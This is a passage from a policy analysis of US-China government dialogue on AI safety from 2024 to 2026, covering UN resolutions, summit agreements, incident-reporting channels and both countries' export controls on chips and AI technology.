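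This reply works better for the claim that a shared minimum existed than for the claim that it could be a foundation. The second claim was about the future, and it was clear in 2024 that the American government might change within a year. If one election could take the United States from leading a UN resolution on AI to voting almost alone against a UN panel of experts, the agreement had depended heavily on the Biden administration's preferences. China's position has been steadier, but it has also been easier to hold, because nothing the UN has created so far constrains Chinese developers.

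American objections have also been mainly about who should govern AI. In the speeches on the panel and at the Security Council, US officials attacked the UN's authority and the prospect of regulation, but they did not disown the March resolution or say that AI systems should go untested. Washington may still accept most of what it wrote in 2024 but not want the UN to act on it.

Votes and speeches cannot settle that, since governments can use them to take positions without committing themselves to much. Votes also don't always divide between a Chinese camp and an American one. According to the United Nations, the United States, Russia, Britain and France all voted in 2025 against a draft on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, although its central demand was for human control. That draft concerned military AI, which the 2024 resolutions leave out, and three of the four states had sponsored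 the March 2024 resolution. A government can endorse human oversight in general and still vote against a specific demand for it when its own weapons are involved.

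## What the two governments did towards each other

The US and Chinese governments held one formal session on AI risks in 2024 and none in 2025, then resumed talks in 2026. They now discuss more of the dangers of advanced AI than they did in May 2024, when Concordia AI saw their views converging. They have agreed on much less about how to address those dangers, and in the autumn of 2026 both moved to restrict exports of AI technology.

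### One session, one agreement and a gap

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start the dialogue in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The director of the US AI Safety Institute, the American government's centre for testing advanced models, took part. Concordia AI inferred from this that the officials may have discussed catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

The two governments held no second session under Biden, but in November 2024 he and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, saw this as a foundation for wider cooperation on AI risk. The agreement is more specific than anything in the two UN resolutions, but it required little of either government because neither wanted to give AI control of its nuclear weapons.

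After that meeting, Chinese officials said they wanted to "engage in dialogue" with the incoming Trump administration, but they had to wait until 2026. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) describes a "two year freeze" in direct engagement on AI safety after the 2024 session. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, also describes the September 2026 talks as the first under Trump. The first eight months of the freeze fell under Biden, so Trump was not the only cause.

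Concordia AI cites the dialogue between the two governments as one sign of convergence. The talks led to an agreement within six months, but the governments then let the dialogue lapse for a year and a half.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. In Beijing in mid-May they agreed to start a new dialogue between their governments, but officials described its purpose differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. China's foreign ministry spoke more broadly of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). There was also talk of "guardrails",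 though The Next Web noted that the two governments had not said publicly what these would cover.

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. The first session took place in the United States in September, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry's spokesperson did not name any delegates or AI topics. Attaching the dialogue to the trade talks gives it regular meetings and senior attention, but it may also tempt negotiators to bargain over safety as they do over tariffs.

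At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another session in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit as a whole. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. It said both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government called the same forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue"; ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements.

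A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said that time had been very short, so the two governments had left specific issues for November. This comes from Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by a social media account linked to Chinese state television. The commentary proposed three tasks:

- Agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control.
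- Settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't.
- Give China and other countries a fuller part in discussions of AI governance.

Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also said they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

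Both lists include incident reporting. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), however, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should follow an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

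On 19 November Trump and Xi met again, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

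That would greatly extend the 2024 nuclear agreement. However, Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "major military actions", which are very different commitments, and Xinhua reported no military agreement. Until China confirms one, Bessent's account is weak evidence of what Xi accepted.

Trump's own remarks were vaguer. He told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he told APEC leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

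The governments had announced no separate date for the November session by the eve of the summit. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have since announced that the session took place.

### Restrictions on investment, chips and AI exports

In October 2024, the US Treasury finalised the investment rule that Fu Cong had criticised in July. On 2 December, about two weeks after the nuclear agreement, the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to advanced memory chips and more chipmaking equipment.

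The Trump administration loosened some export controls and tightened others. Shortly before the May 2026 summit, it cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, though The Next Web reported that none had yet shipped. Around the same time, a House committee advanced a bill to align American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment, according to Fudan University.

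The summit discussions did not cover chip controls. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to China's progress towards making its own chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

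China had proposed its own restrictions on 16 October, three weeks after the Washington summit. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft lists 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would face controls on deploying restricted models abroad, but not on offering access through websites or apps. Technology that developers have already made public is exempt. Exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

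A government can consistently discuss AI risks with a rival while restricting that rival's access to technology. Both countries may suffer if criminals use an AI model to attack banks or if a malfunction looks like an act of war, so both gain from preventing such events. But advanced chips help determine which country leads, so either country's gains in chips come largely at the other's expense.

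Some Americans also see the restrictions as a way to make the talks succeed. Bessent said the United States could hold talks with China because "we are in the lead", according to ORF Middle East's *Chips Without Architecture*. McGuire doubts that Beijing will negotiate in good faith, so in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* he argues for a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls. China's commerce ministry said one aim of its draft was to prevent misuse.

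Cai Cuihong, a Fudan University scholar whom Concordia AI quotes, argues that if each country seeks security through a technological lead, both may end up less secure. She also warns against making AI security "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange.

The July resolution calls for a non-discriminatory business environment but does not settle whether governments may make exceptions for security. The United States could therefore sponsor the resolution while treating its chip controls as security policy. China accused Washington of failing to live up to the call, but can now defend its own export controls in the same way. The exemption for public technology at least fits the resolution's support for open-source AI.

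The restrictions make practical cooperation harder, though they do not show that the two governments disagree about AI's dangers. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, and warns that distrust could slow even that. Useful exchanges on testing may be hard to keep to this limit, because test results can show what a model can do.

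### How far their views have moved

The best evidence of convergence is that both governments now talk about keeping advanced AI under control. In July 2026 Xi said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In September TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, described deception and disobedience by models as risks. Both statements appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The collection is one-sided because MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to limit advanced AI, chose statements that show China's willingness to cooperate. But the statements are official, and they partly overlap with Bessent's agenda.

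The two governments are further apart on remedies. In the July speech Xi also called for laws, monitoring and "a consensus-based global governance framework", while Trump rejects global rules. Bessent said in New York that the two countries' approaches "will not always converge".

Concordia AI has been more careful about the 2026 talks than it was in May 2024. In May 2026 it wrote that the new dialogue "could pave the way for more substantive breakthroughs", that the agenda and participants remained unclear, and that China had not confirmed Bessent's timetable. It did not claim that views were converging.

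Most of the piece reports the views of Chinese experts, with a warning that these are not official policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends narrower projects, such as technical exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises. She also proposes ways to communicate about AI incidents, and the two governments agreed to set these up four months later.

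Concordia AI's autumn briefs also have restrained headlines. On 10 September it promised "three signals" ahead of the talks, and on 23 September it looked to China's new safety framework for clues before the summit. Its 15 October headline was about what came next and did not mention a breakthrough. Two weeks later it said that China's export controls were "not the end of open weight", a term for models that anyone can download and run. This caution suits the evidence better than the earlier talk of growing convergence, because the dialogue has so far produced more plans than results.

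### What brought the talks about

No official or participant appears to have credited the UN resolutions with helping the talks. The resolutions cannot explain the original dialogue, because Biden and Xi agreed on it four months before the March resolution passed. The leaders' agreement may instead have made it easier for China to sponsor an American text, but there is no direct evidence for that either. Concordia AI listed the dialogue and the resolutions separately in its review of 2024 and did not suggest that one had led to the other.

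China's foreign ministry traced the 2026 dialogue to the exchange between Trump and Xi in Beijing, and its commerce ministry said the two leaders' consensus had guided the September consultations. Chinese officials routinely credit their leaders, but the timing supports these claims because the main agreements came out of summits.

More capable AI systems gave the leaders a reason to talk. Just before the Beijing summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that AI belonged on the agenda because models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. It expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank, also cited Mythos that week when it argued for managing AI risks together. Chinese commentators said that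 Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead (Asia Times, 2026), which was almost the opposite of what Bessent had said.

The resolutions could still have had an indirect influence. The March resolution encourages testing before deployment and incident reporting, and both are now on Bessent's agenda. But both ideas were familiar in AI safety before 2024, and an administration attacking the UN's role in AI had little reason to borrow them from a UN text.

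Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua University, wants the bilateral talks to influence the UN. He proposes extending the US-China agreement on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and bringing it into UN discussions. The United States voted against a UN draft on AI in nuclear command in 2025, which suggests that this would be difficult.
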